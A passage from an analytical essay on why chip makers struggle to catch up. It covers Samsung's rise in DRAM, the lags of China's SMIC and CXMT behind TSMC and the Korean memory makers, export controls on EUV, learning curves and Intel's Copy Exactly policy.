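Entering late was expensive because each generation of chips sold for only five or six years. A firm that entered 40 months after the leader, as Samsung did with its 64K chip, would have about two years of sales left, compared with four or five for a firm that entered after 12 months. Prices were also usually highest at the beginning, so each reduction in the lag made the next generation easier to pay for.

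Finally, Korean firms could buy the machines they needed from abroad. In 1989 Korea imported 97 percent of its chip-making equipment and 90 percent of the raw materials. Much of the equipment came from Japan, whose chip makers were Samsung's main competitors. A researcher at Hyundai's institute told S. Ran Kim that this dependence was an advantage, because Korean firms could combine the best American and Japanese machines while Japanese firms tended to stick with their usual suppliers. He had reason to play down the problem, but Korean factories achieved very good yields (the share of chips on each wafer that work). Chinese memory makers such as CXMT can't count on the same access.

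### Three years of losses

All of this required money that the chip business didn't have. Samsung reportedly invested three times its chip revenue in the business in 1984 and 1985. Meanwhile, Japanese competition was driving prices down. FAB reports that the price of a 64K chip fell from $3.50 to $0.35 by 1985, and that Samsung's accumulated chip losses passed $300 million by the end of 1986, more than the subsidiary's equity.

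An independent company with Samsung's losses on chips would probably have gone bankrupt. Samsung's chip business belonged to a chaebol, a family-controlled group of companies in many industries, and the group's profits from telecommunications and consumer electronics covered the losses. The founder, Lee Byung-chul, could also commit the whole group to the project without convincing outside investors.

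Samsung and the Japanese firms kept investing during the recession of 1985–86, while most American producers, including Intel, left DRAM. The popular account, in which everyone but Samsung cut back, is only half right. The Japanese firms were moving quickly to the 1M chip, which left the older generations to Samsung. By the end of the decade, they were also investing in custom chips, which they expected to be more profitable than memory.

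Samsung's spending advantage is clearer from 1988 to 1991, when it invested an average of $396 million a year in DRAM, 2.3 times as much as Toshiba, the largest Japanese investor. Part of this went on equipment for 8-inch silicon wafers, when most of the industry used 6-inch ones. The larger wafers required 1.4 times the investment and produced 1.8 times as much output. Because Samsung bought during a recession, suppliers gave it discounts that reduced the investment to 1.2 times that for 6-inch wafers. Its investment per unit of output was therefore a third lower than with 6-inch wafers, compared with 22 percent lower at full price.

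Samsung might still have failed without a trade dispute between its American and Japanese rivals. American producers had accused Japanese firms of dumping, or selling chips abroad at unfairly low prices, and in 1986 the two governments signed an agreement that effectively set a minimum price for DRAM. The price of 256K chips, which would normally have kept falling, rose slightly over the next three years. Japanese firms made an estimated $3–4 billion in extra profit, and Samsung could sell its older chips at prices that helped it recover its investment.

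Samsung's chip business became profitable in 1987. S. Ran Kim attributes the turnaround mainly to the agreement, while Han credits a boom in personal computers. Both would have raised Samsung's revenue at the same time, so we can't tell from the turnaround alone which mattered more.

The agreement helps explain how Samsung stayed in business long enough to sell its 1M chip, but not why its engineers were catching up, because they had a working chip before the higher prices could have funded their work. A follower can match the leader's technology and still fail if it runs out of money first, much as EMI invented the CT scanner but lost the market.

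### The firms that didn't become Samsung

Samsung is famous because it succeeded, so its lags are a poor guide to how long a typical follower takes. Hyundai is a better example of what could go wrong. It entered the industry in the same year, and it too belonged to a rich chaebol and set up a team in Silicon Valley.

Hyundai chose SRAM, a faster kind of memory than DRAM, to avoid competing directly with Japanese firms. SRAM was harder to make, and design faults kept yields too low until the end of 1985. Hyundai then switched to DRAM and licensed designs from Vitelic, a small American company, but Hyundai's yield on Vitelic's 256K chip stayed below 30 percent. It eventually learned to manufacture the chip well, partly by producing it under contract for Texas Instruments, and made its first profit in 1988.

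Samsung and Hyundai had similar financial backing, so capital alone can't explain the difference between them. Samsung had been making simpler chips since the 1970s, while Hyundai was new to electronics. Hyundai also chose the wrong product and a worse design. Goldstar, the third Korean firm to enter DRAM, waited until 1989 and used technology from Hitachi.

Like Samsung, Hyundai and Goldstar eventually caught up, and by the mid-1990s they were also among the first to mass-produce 16M chips. This makes it less likely that Samsung's success was a fluke, but the three successes are not independent, because the firms came from the same country at the same time and benefited from the same price floor. Hyundai then took over Goldstar's chip business, and the combined company, Hynix, struggled financially until the early 2000s. According to Moon, 42 companies declined to buy Hynix before the SK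 Group bought it in 2012.

Samsung was also lucky in at least one important decision. By the late 1980s, engineers could no longer fit all the memory cells on the flat surface of a chip. They could dig trenches into the silicon or stack the cells in layers above it, and the leading manufacturers were evenly divided. Toshiba and NEC, then the two largest DRAM makers, chose trenches, while Samsung and Hitachi chose stacking. Yields fell at Toshiba and NEC, which had to switch methods midway, and Samsung overtook them. Samsung chose stacking because stacked cells were easier to shrink, but experienced competitors had considered the same problem and chosen trenches.

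DRAM continued to eliminate producers after Samsung took the lead. Ali and Park's table of market shares includes several.

| Company | Share of DRAM production, 2006 | Share, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung (Korea) | 25% | 41% |
| Hynix (Korea) | 15% | 21% |
| Elpida (Japan) | 7% | 16% |
| Qimonda (Germany) | 10% | 0% |
| Powerchip (Taiwan) | 10% | 3% |
| ProMOS (Taiwan) | 7% | 2% |
| SMIC (China) | 4% | 0% |

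Elpida, which combined the DRAM businesses of NEC, Hitachi and Mitsubishi, gained market share but still went bankrupt, and Micron bought it in 2013. The table understates how many firms failed because it leaves out those that gave up before 2006. Estimating a follower's chances properly would require a list of every company that tried to enter.

Catching up also became harder. No company displaced Samsung as the largest memory producer between 1993 and 2015, when Jang-Sup Shin published his study. He argues that Samsung kept investing early and heavily as the leader, as followers had previously done to catch up with incumbents. It began testing 12-inch wafers in 1997, two to four years before its competitors, and from 1993 to 2000 it spent 4.7 times as much on DRAM as the average of the four main Japanese producers. Much of his evidence comes from Samsung's own data and officials, who may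 overstate how deliberate this was, but the market shares are consistent with his argument. Firms trying to catch up with Samsung therefore faced a more committed leader than Samsung had, since the earlier leaders were cautious about new equipment and had begun to look for better businesses.

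## How far behind are China's SMIC and CXMT?

SMIC, China's largest contract chip manufacturer, makes logic chips to other companies' designs. In late 2025 its best chips were about as dense as those that TSMC, the Taiwanese market leader, had started producing in 2020. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, trails the Korean leaders by one to six years, depending on the product and on what counts as matching them.

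Samsung could buy the same machines as its rivals in the 1980s, but SMIC and CXMT can't today. The most advanced chips require EUV lithography, which prints patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and export controls keep them out of China.

### SMIC's lag at each node

A node is a generation of the process used to make logic chips. Labels such as 7nm no longer refer to the size of anything on the chip, and SMIC calls its newest processes N+1, N+2 and N+3 instead.

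| SMIC process | SMIC's date | Closest TSMC process | TSMC's date | Lag | Evidence for SMIC's date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28nm | 2015 | 28nm | 2011 | 4 years | Company announcement |
| 14nm | 2019 | 16nm | 2015 | 4 years | Company announcement |
| N+1 | By 2022 | 7nm (N7) | 2018 | Up to 4 years | Chips on sale |
| N+2 | 2023 | 7nm (N7) | 2018 | 5 years | Huawei phone |
| N+3 | 2025 | 6nm (N6) | 2020 | 5 years | Huawei phone |
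| None yet | – | 5nm (N5) | 2020 | Over 6 years so far | – |

TSMC's dates are the years it announced volume production. For the three newest SMIC processes, outsiders had to infer the dates from finished products. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, write that their firm, SemiAnalysis, reported N+1 chips on sale in 2022. They also identify N+2 and N+3 in Huawei phone chips from late 2023 and late 2025. Because the table uses whole years, each lag could be wrong by almost a year in either direction.

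SMIC's lag at 5nm hasn't ended, so it resembles a drug class that still has only one drug. Leaving this lag out would make SMIC look closer to TSMC than it is.

Huawei's phone chips show the same gap for a single designer. In 2020, TSMC made the Kirin 9000 for Huawei on its 5nm process. Export controls ended that business late in the year, and Huawei had no new flagship chip until August 2023, when it released one that SMIC had made on N+2, a 7nm-class process. Five years after Huawei lost access to TSMC, it still couldn't get an equally advanced process in China. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) concluded that even N+3, the successor to N+2, was "significantly less scaled" than the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

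### What a teardown can measure

Before TechInsights examined the Kirin 9030, observers disagreed about whether its process was 5nm, 6nm or an improved N+2, and SMIC had published no roadmap that could settle the question. In a teardown, analysts buy the phone, take out the chip and photograph its circuits. They then cut thin slices through the chip and use an electron microscope to view the transistors and wiring from the side. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* also reconstructs the manufacturing steps, including the set of masks that carry the patterns.

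SemiAnalysis compared the Kirin 9030 with the Helio G99, a cheap phone chip that TSMC makes on N6. In both chips, the transistors' gates repeat every 57 nanometres. Standard cells, the small blocks designers use to build logic circuits, are 228 nanometres high on N+3 and 240 on N6, so a cell of the same width takes up 5 percent less area on N+3. This accounts for the whole difference in density, which is 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre on N+3 and 107.7 million on N6.

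Ahmad and Wagner calculate these densities from the areas of two common circuits, a simple logic gate weighted at 60 percent and a storage element weighted at 40 percent, rather than by counting the transistors on each chip. The method allows a fair comparison of two processes, but designers rarely pack transistors this tightly throughout a real chip.

Comparing chips on a single dimension can be misleading. Transistors on SMIC's N+3 process are 38 percent less dense than on the densest version of 18A, Intel's newest process. But N+3's finest wires repeat every 32.5 nanometres, compared with 36 on Panther Lake, a processor Intel makes on 18A. Those wires only connect transistors within a cell, yet Cnews.cz's *Čínská čipová technologie sílí* carried a headline suggesting that SMIC's circuits were denser than Intel's. Ahmad and Wagner put the wire comparison in their own title, then describe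 it as cherry-picked.

Teardowns have other limits. SemiAnalysis measured only a few slices, so its figures are approximate. Analysts also see only a chip that worked well enough to sell, so they can't directly determine how many chips SMIC threw away or what a wafer cost. But SemiAnalysis and its competitor TechInsights both concluded that N+3 is an improved 7nm-class process.

### Printing fine lines without EUV

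SMIC prints its finest patterns with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a wavelength of 193 nanometres, compared with 13.5 nanometres for EUV light. Kwang and Lee explain in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* that in immersion DUV machines, a thin layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer helps to focus the light. Even with the water, a single exposure can at best print lines that repeat about every 80 nanometres, while some features on N+3 repeat every 32 nanometres.

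SMIC uses multiple patterning to make finer patterns than its machines can print directly. Ahmad and Wagner infer from the spacing of the transistors that SMIC starts with lines that repeat every 128 nanometres. It coats them with a thin film, etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of the lines, and then removes the lines. Each line leaves two thin walls behind, so the pattern repeats every 64 nanometres. Repeating the process on the walls reduces the spacing to 32 nanometres. SMIC then needs more masks to cut away the parts that the circuit doesn't use.

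SMIC appears to use this quadruple patterning for both the transistors and the finest wires. TSMC's finest wires on N6 repeat about every 40 nanometres, which requires only double patterning.

Each doubling adds coating and etching steps, and each cut has to line up with a pattern a few nanometres wide. Small losses also add up, so if ten extra steps each ruined 1 percent of the chips, SMIC would lose almost 10 percent of its output.

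Cnews.cz estimates that quadruple patterning takes at least four times as long on the lithography machine. That would be true if the machine exposed each layer four times through different masks. With the method that Ahmad and Wagner describe, the machine prints the basic lines only once, and much of the extra cost comes from other steps.

SMIC also saved space by using fewer fins, the thin vertical strips of silicon that carry current through a transistor. Early transistors of this type had three or four fins. Those on N+3 have two, which take up less room but carry less current. TSMC also offers N6 customers a faster cell with three fins, but SemiAnalysis found no such cell in the parts of the Kirin 9030 it examined.

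### Five answers for one chip

The Kirin 9030 came out in late 2025. Its lag depends on what it has to match.

| Yardstick | Closest match | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing of the finest wires | Intel's Panther Lake | None |
| Overall performance | Android flagships from about 2022 | 3 years |
| Main core, work per clock cycle | Arm's Cortex-X2, 2021 | 4 years |
| Transistor density | TSMC's N6, 2020 | 5 years |
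| Main core, speed at the same power | Slower than Apple's M1, 2020 | More than 5 years |

In Ahmad and Wagner's comparisons, the main core of Apple's M1 is still 57 percent faster than the main core of Huawei's Kirin at about the same power. The gap in efficiency is even wider against Apple's low-power core, which is 20 percent faster than the Kirin's main core but draws 1 watt instead of 4.5, so it does more than five times as much work per watt.

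Speed and efficiency are imperfect measures of SMIC's lag because they also depend on how well Huawei designed the cores. A better design could make the phone faster without any change at the factory, and a worse one could hide an improvement in manufacturing. Density is a better measure because it depends less on design.

People can therefore disagree about the gap without disputing any of the measurements. In November 2026, the Beijing industry analyst Xiang Ligang said the gap with the international frontier was "no longer wide", according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Ahmad and Wagner conclude that China isn't closing the gap with TSMC, Intel and Samsung. Xiang pointed to progress across the industry, including lithography equipment, while Ahmad and Wagner compared the most advanced processes.

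Yield and cost would probably show a longer lag than density does, but outsiders know little about either. MForum.ru's *Китай нарастит производство передовых чипов в 5 раз за 2 года?* (2026) mentions a rumour that SMIC's 7nm yield is 30 percent. The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m* reports a gross margin of 29.9 percent for the third quarter of 2026, but that is weak evidence about advanced chips because it covers everything SMIC makes, including many chips on older and easier processes.

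SMIC is also short of capacity. MForum.ru, citing Nikkei Asia, puts China's capacity for 7nm and 5nm-class chips at about 20,000 wafers, with plans for 100,000 a month within one to two years. Liang and Li (2026) argue in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that this shortage is a more immediate obstacle for Chinese AI chips than design. Still, SMIC produces chips in volume. Huawei says it has shipped more than 100 million devices with Kirin chips since 2023, according to Global Times' *Huawei’s Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* (2026). SMIC is also licensing N+2 and N+3 to another Chinese manufacturer, Hua Hong, on the government's orders.

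Huawei can't go back to TSMC, so it has reason to buy chips that a customer with a choice might reject as too expensive or inefficient. This is partly why SMIC's N+3 process reached the market in 2025. If SMIC had to win customers away from TSMC's N6 process to count as matching it, SMIC's lag would be longer than five years and would not have ended yet.

### Two layers of silicon

Huawei's next phone chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, makes density harder to compare because it stacks two dies, or pieces of silicon. Huawei claims the chip has 55 percent more transistors per square millimetre on the same process (Li, 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test*).

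凤凰网's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) gives Huawei's figures as about 155 million transistors per square millimetre for the older chip and 238 million for the new one. But Huawei's roadmap measures stacked chips by their footprint, according to Ahmad and Wagner, and the new chip has two layers of silicon within that footprint. Dividing by the area of both layers gives 119 million, less than the older chip's figure. Measuring by footprint would also raise other companies' figures. Ahmad and Wagner calculate that a 2026 AI chip from AMD would reach 460 million, compared with the 295 million that Huawei is aiming for in 2031.

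Huawei had described a design that splits logic circuits between the layers, but the first photographs of the chip show logic on one die and memory on the other. Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* likens this to a technique AMD already uses. A commentator who studied the photographs identified the logic die as N+3 and the memory die as the older N+2.

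The stacked design may still have produced a better phone chip. The research firm Bernstein estimates that Huawei's lag behind Apple in phone chips fell from about four years to three with the Kirin 9050 Pro. If the commentator is right about the process, Huawei narrowed the gap without a new SMIC node, while SMIC's lag at 5nm grew by another year.

### CXMT and the dispute over memory

CXMT was the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker in the second quarter of 2026, with about 10 percent of global revenue. Its lag also depends on the standard. The table includes DDR5, the current memory for PCs and servers, and HBM (high-bandwidth memory), a stack of DRAM chips that supplies data quickly to AI processors. The leaders' dates are the years when Korean or American companies announced products or mass production.

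| Product or process | CXMT | Leaders | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDR5 | About the end of 2024 | 2020 | 4 years |
| G4, the process behind its DDR5 and HBM3 | Full production in 2025 | 2019 (the 1z generation) | 6 years |
| HBM3E, by name | Limited production due by the end of 2026 | Early 2024 | Almost 3 years |
| HBM3E, by performance in tests | Limited production due by the end of 2026 | Mid-2022 (HBM3) | 4.5 years |

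DRAM makers now name their process generations, from oldest to newest, 1x, 1y, 1z, 1a, 1b and 1c. The comparison of CXMT's G4 with 1z comes from the Kirin 9030 teardown, which found CXMT memory in some phones and Samsung memory in others. From X-ray scans, Ahmad and Wagner judge CXMT's chips to be about as dense as other makers' 1z chips. The Samsung chips they identified were 1a, which has shipped in volume since 2022. CXMT's memory was good enough for the same line of flagship phones despite being a generation behind.

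CXMT's newest claims would put it closer to the leaders. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reports that CXMT says it already mass-produces LPDDR6, a new kind of phone memory. The industry body JEDEC only published the LPDDR6 standard in July 2025, so if the claim is true, CXMT can't be much more than a year behind anyone in that product.

Shim Dae-yong, a professor who spent 26 years at SK Hynix, thinks Chinese memory makers are more than five years behind Korea's, not two or three, and that the gap may be widening (TrendForce, *HBM Expert Says Korea–China Memory Gap Exceeds 5 Years*, 2026). He says Micron could make 1a chips with multiple patterning, but EUV becomes practically indispensable from 1b onward. Chinese firms also have less experience of developing memory jointly with customers such as Nvidia and Google.

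Shim's estimate fits the process row in the table, while the estimate of two to three years fits the HBM3E row based only on the product's name. His prediction about EUV will be easier to test. CXMT says its next process, G5, uses quadruple patterning to reach a half-pitch (half the distance at which a pattern repeats) of 11.95 nanometres. TechInsights measured 14.8 nanometres on G4 but hadn't yet analysed G5 when Tom's Hardware asked. A teardown of G5 could show how far CXMT has got without EUV, but it wouldn't show the yield.

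CXMT's HBM yield is poor, though it is known only roughly. Two people told Reuters that only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's HBM3E chips met specifications, compared with around 70 percent at SK Hynix, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. If a processed wafer cost both companies the same, each working chip would cost CXMT 2.3 to 3.5 times as much. One of the sources also said that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like HBM3, the previous generation.

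CXMT had planned to mass-produce HBM3 in the first half of 2026, but by April it was ordering only enough material for samples, according to ZDNet Korea's *中 D램 업체, HBM3 개발 난항…韓 추격 아직 '시기 상조'*. It is now going ahead with HBM3E despite poor yields because Chinese AI chip designers are desperate for memory. The United States restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024, and designers who find it through unofficial channels can pay several times the normal price. The lag of almost three years therefore partly reflects customers' willingness to tolerate poor yields. CXMT may reach volume production in 2027, while the leaders are already mass-producing HBM4, the next generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*.

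CXMT can afford the losses on HBM for now. It made a net profit of 132 billion yuan ($19.6 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, after losing 5.3 billion yuan a year earlier. Its technology can't have improved enough in a year to explain the change. A memory shortage had driven up prices, which helped CXMT much as the 1986 price floor helped Samsung. CXMT is building more factories.

### Before and after the export controls

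According to Jacobs's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, the United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to block EUV sales to China. The United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019 and extended its controls to China's whole chip industry in 2022. Dutch rules later restricted some of the better DUV machines too.

SMIC was about four years behind TSMC at 28nm and at 14nm, so it wasn't catching up before the controls took hold. Since then, the lag has been up to four years at N+1, five at N+2 and N+3, and more than six at 5nm. That is a modest slowdown, based on very few cases.

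The slowdown is greatest where EUV matters most, which is better evidence that the controls had an effect. TSMC made its original 7nm chips with DUV machines and first used EUV on a later version, N7+, so SMIC could reach 7nm the same way. But TSMC's 5nm process relied on EUV, so SMIC has to find another way to match it.

SMIC might have fallen behind at 5nm even if it could have bought every machine it wanted, because advanced chips are hard to make. GlobalFoundries, an American manufacturer that was free to buy EUV machines, gave up on 7nm in 2018 because of the expense.

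Ahmad and Wagner present SMIC's N+3, made under heavy export controls, as comparable to TSMC's N6, made without them. The comparison shows how much more complex SMIC's process is at a given density. It can't show how advanced SMIC would be with EUV, because TSMC was already four years ahead before the controls.

The controls also helped SMIC in one respect. Huawei had been one of TSMC's largest customers, its only customer for N7+ and one of its first for 5nm. Without the controls, Huawei would probably have stayed with TSMC, and SMIC would have had no comparable buyer for its most advanced chips. The Chinese government would also have had less reason to pay for a domestic industry. SMIC now earns 91 percent of its revenue in China.

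Export controls have probably lengthened SMIC's lag at 5nm and beyond, but no one knows by how much. For CXMT, even a before-and-after comparison is impossible, because it only started producing DRAM in 2019.

### China's own lithography machines

China is also trying to replace the machines it can't buy. In July 2026, a source told Reuters that Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai, had begun mass-producing immersion DUV machines. According to The Standard's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026), the company planned to make about five that year and 20 in 2027. The machines still need testing and are far from matching ASML's. They would matter most if foreign governments stopped ASML from supplying or servicing DUV machines in China, since SMIC and CXMT both depend on ASML's machines.

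An EUV machine is much further off. In early 2025, a team in Shenzhen that includes former ASML engineers completed a prototype built partly from old ASML components. When Reuters reported on the prototype that December, it could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. The official target for working chips is 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

ASML took 18 years to go from its first demonstration in 2001 to commercial machines in 2019, according to IO+'s *China’s all-or-nothing race for chip independence* (2025). At that pace, the Chinese machine would be ready for sale in 2043. A follower should be faster, because it knows the approach works and can hire people who have done it before. But the 2028 and 2030 dates are for working chips from a prototype, and a machine that can run cheaply all day in a factory would take longer. The prototype's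 mirrors are also less precise than those the German company Carl Zeiss makes for ASML.

In 2026 the Chinese startup Langdao Silex exhibited an EUV light source that it says produces 15 watts. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* compares this with about 10 watts in ASML's demonstration machines in 2007 and up to 11 watts in early machines in 2012. That would make the backward-looking gap for the light source alone 14 to 19 years. The gap is probably larger, because Langdao seems to measure the power where the light is produced, before some is lost on the way to the wafer. The company expects to need another three to five years to commercialise its source.

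SMIC will probably have to keep using DUV for the next few years. Ahmad and Wagner think that a future N+4 process could match the density of TSMC's 5nm by using even more quadruple patterning. They expect N+4 to take longer than the roughly two years SMIC took to get from N+2 to N+3. On that estimate, N+4 would arrive in late 2027 at the earliest, more than seven years after TSMC's 5nm.

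## Why is a chip manufacturing process hard to copy?

The usual explanations for why chip makers find it hard to catch up are the cost of a modern factory, about $20 billion, and the know-how needed to run one well, which the leaders have built up over decades. A rich company or a government can provide the money quickly, but know-how takes years to build up unless the follower can license it or hire people who have it. Capital seems to limit how many firms can try to keep up. Among the firms that can afford to try, know-how explains more of the lag than capital does.

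### Five hundred steps

A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits on a silicon wafer by repeatedly depositing thin films, printing patterns on them and etching parts of them away. Intel (1998) puts the number of steps at 300 to 500. Wafers return to some areas of the factory more than twenty times.

Suppose each step ruins the same small share of the chips, independently of the other steps. The yield is then the share that survives one step, raised to the power of the number of steps.

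| Chips that survive each step | Yield after 500 steps |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 95% |

A firm with a 99.9 percent yield at each step throws away almost four chips in ten, while a firm with a 99.99 percent yield throws away one in twenty. If a processed wafer costs both firms the same, each working chip costs the first firm 57 percent more, even though the two firms would be hard to tell apart at any single step.

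The formula gives a sense of the precision required, although real steps aren't independent, because a slight error in one may do damage only in combination with another. By Intel's figures, 40 percent of wafers made it through the factory in 1975, 40 percent of the chips on those wafers worked, and 90 percent of those survived assembly and testing, which multiplies out to an overall yield of 14 percent. By 1997 the three figures were 90, 85 and 99 percent, for an overall yield of 76 percent. With 400 steps in the factory, the 1997 figures imply that 99.93 percent of chips survived each one.

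Yield has a large effect on cost. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, cite an OECD estimate that yield factors accounted for about 80 percent of the cost of making a 64K DRAM chip in 1982. They also note that as many as 90 percent of chips may be faulty when a firm starts making a new product, but fewer than 10 percent once the firm has enough experience.

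### What experience is worth

Economists describe this improvement with a learning curve, in which the cost of a unit falls by a fixed share each time cumulative output doubles. If the first unit costs *c* and the share is *r*, the cost after *Q* units is

*c* × *Q*^*b*, where *b* = log₂(1 − *r*)

With a learning rate of 20 percent, the learning-curve exponent *b* is about −0.32. A chip that costs $10 to make after the first million chips costs $8 after two million, $6.40 after four million and $5.12 after eight million. A follower that has made one million chips has a cost per chip 95 percent higher than a leader that has made eight million.

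Irwin and Klenow estimated learning rates for seven generations of DRAM, using quarterly shipments from 32 firms between 1974 and 1992. The average rate was 20 percent. Japanese firms, which were then taking over the market, learned no faster than the others.

Firms also learned from one another. A firm learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from a rival making one, whether or not the rival was in the same country. Suppose that a rival's chip adds 0.3 times as much experience as one's own, and that the leader and follower in the example are the only producers. The follower then has the equivalent of 3.4 million chips of experience and the leader 8.3 million, which reduces the follower's cost disadvantage from 95 percent to 33 percent.

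Irwin and Klenow couldn't tell how the knowledge travelled, but one route is hiring. Shin reports that a senior Samsung engineer moved to Hynix in 2001 and introduced Samsung's system of mass production there, which Shin considers crucial to Hynix's recovery a few years later. Shin's source is an interview with the engineer, who had reason to emphasise his own part. Still, Hynix was short of money at the time and couldn't outspend its rivals, so this is one case in which a follower improved by acquiring know-how.

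The estimates have two weaknesses. First, Irwin and Klenow had no data on costs, so they inferred them from prices and market shares using a model of competition. Second, some results are sensitive to the model's assumptions. When they allowed for a steady change in costs over time, the learning rate for the 1M chip fell from 18 to 1 percent, and the rate for the 4M chip rose from 19 to 32 percent. The average over all generations changed much less.

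The other weakness, which matters more for judging followers, is that the data cover only firms that sold DRAM chips and leave out those that tried to make them but never got a product to market. The firms in the sample may have been unusually good at learning from others, in which case a typical newcomer would benefit less from its rivals' experience.

Experience with one generation of DRAM clearly helped with the next in only two of seven cases. Seven firms without experience of the previous generation entered the market with the 64K chip, while five left. Each new generation partly erased established firms' advantage, which helps explain how Samsung could start at 64K.

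Newcomers may find it harder to catch up in logic chips. In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (2024), Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues studied more recent data, from 2004 to 2019, and found that a foundry (a contract chip manufacturer) carries learning from one technology to another. If so, a newcomer has to compete with what the leader learned from its earlier processes.

The size of the effect is less certain. The February 2026 revision of the study puts the learning rate at around 22 percent, but NBER's *A Global Perspective on Industrial Policy and the Semiconductor Industry* (2024), a summary of an earlier version, gives 3.4 percent. Without spillovers, a follower with an eighth of the leader's output would have costs 111 percent higher at a learning rate of 22 percent, but only 11 percent higher at 3.4 percent. The newer figure agrees with Irwin and Klenow's, but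 such a large change between versions means that the estimate depends heavily on the model.

### Copying one's own factory

Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that improvement along the learning curve comes from deliberate work to raise yields, rather than automatically from producing more. Some of what engineers learn applies only where they developed the process, so the firm loses it when production moves to another factory. Firms introduced new processes more successfully if they had a dedicated development facility, built it near the factory and used the same equipment in both. Introducing a new process also slowed progress on existing ones, because engineers had to leave them to fix problems with the new one.

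According to Shin, Samsung was the only major chip maker to build its design and production facilities on the same site, and its engineers worked together from design through mass production. Toshiba often developed a new generation of flash memory first, but Samsung got it to market sooner.

Intel had trouble moving processes even between its own factories. In the 1980s, yields dropped every time it transferred a new technology to manufacturing, then slowly recovered. The company called this the "Intel U", after the shape of the graph. With its 1.0-micron process, the second and third factories made their own changes to the equipment and procedures, and then needed several months to catch up with the first. With the next process, it took about a year to reach equal yields.

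Starting with its 0.5-micron process, Intel adopted a policy called Copy Exactly. Each new factory had to copy everything that might affect the process, unless this was physically impossible or a change had an overwhelming advantage. That included the diameter of the pipes and the number of bends in them. Engineers could not use a different pump and fewer bends in a vacuum line, even if the pressure would be the same. If a measurement didn't match, they had to find the cause rather than compensate by adjusting something else.

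In STVP's *Copy Exactly* (2024), a talk from Stanford University's entrepreneurship programme, a speaker from Intel says that Intel's factories even have the same paint and tiles. When Intel introduced the copying policy, someone asked whether the 21 people at the meeting could vote on it, and he said that they could, but that he had 22 votes.

Intel reports that two new factories then matched the yields of the original development line. The policy also made faults easier to find. When a subtle problem appeared in the chips' metal wiring, engineers had only a few differences between the factories to check. They narrowed the cause to two variables, and within a week a simple experiment traced it to a typing error in a process recipe. Testing every combination of changed and unchanged variables takes four trials for two variables and 1,024 for ten.

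Intel copied the bends in the pipes because it didn't know which details it could safely change. Some of its know-how was therefore in the arrangement of the factory, not in any document or engineer's head. *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies* (Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery, 2001) similarly argues that introducing a new process successfully depends on reproducing complex routines within the firm.

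Intel's factories had advantages that a rival lacks, including the original documents and access to the people who had written them. If Intel still needed up to a year to match its own yields in the early cases, an outsider would presumably need longer. However, Intel's account is not an independent test, and it compares different generations of technology.

A chipmaker can still transfer its know-how to a distant factory. Goldberg (2024) notes that TSMC's Arizona factory was reportedly on track to meet its 2025 production targets, although many observers had expected it to fail. Reproducing a process without the owner's help is harder than moving it to a new country with that help.

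### What a factory costs

In 1998, a fab contained about $2 billion worth of equipment, and Intel reported that the cost of bringing a new one into production was doubling every three to six years. One of its engineers warned of future factories that would cost $20 billion. Bown and Wang (2024) put the cost of a new fab at about $20 billion. A tenfold increase in 26 years means that costs doubled roughly every eight years, more slowly than Intel had reported. The comparison is rough because the 1998 figure covers only equipment and neither figure is adjusted for inflation.

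Firms build these factories to make each chip cheaper. By Shin's figures, the move from 8-inch to 12-inch wafers cut the investment per unit of output by 26 percent at full price, slightly more than the earlier move to 8-inch wafers did. But a firm gets the full benefit only if it can sell the larger output, and the market can support only a limited number of factories that size.

The number of competitors has fallen sharply. Of the 32 firms in Irwin and Klenow's DRAM data, only Samsung, Micron and SK Hynix (formed from the merged businesses of Hyundai and Goldstar) still make DRAM. In logic chips, more than twenty companies had a leading-edge process in the early 2000s. By the time the industry reached 7nm, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel were still competing at the frontier, though SMIC followed later.

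GlobalFoundries stopped competing to make the most advanced chips in August 2018, when it ended development of its 7nm process. Its owner, the Abu Dhabi government's investment fund Mubadala, had the money to continue, but the company decided that it couldn't expect enough sales to justify the investment. For a firm with rich backers, the cost of a factory is an obstacle mainly when the expected return is too low. GlobalFoundries had also struggled with know-how. A few years earlier, it had dropped its own 14nm process and licensed Samsung's.

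Poor know-how also raises the capital cost of each working chip. If a firm spreads the cost of a $20 billion factory over five years, the factory depreciates by about $11 million a day whether or not the chips work. A firm that takes six extra months to reach good yields therefore bears $2 billion of depreciation with little to sell. When a follower appears to have run out of money, the underlying cause may be that it learned too slowly.

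### Firms with money that fell behind

One way to separate the two causes is to look at followers that had plenty of money. Goldberg and colleagues do this by comparing countries. They estimate that China's subsidies are similar to those of other chip-making countries relative to market size, yet China has struggled to reach the frontier. They found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology, and they think China's poorer access to that technology explains the difference.

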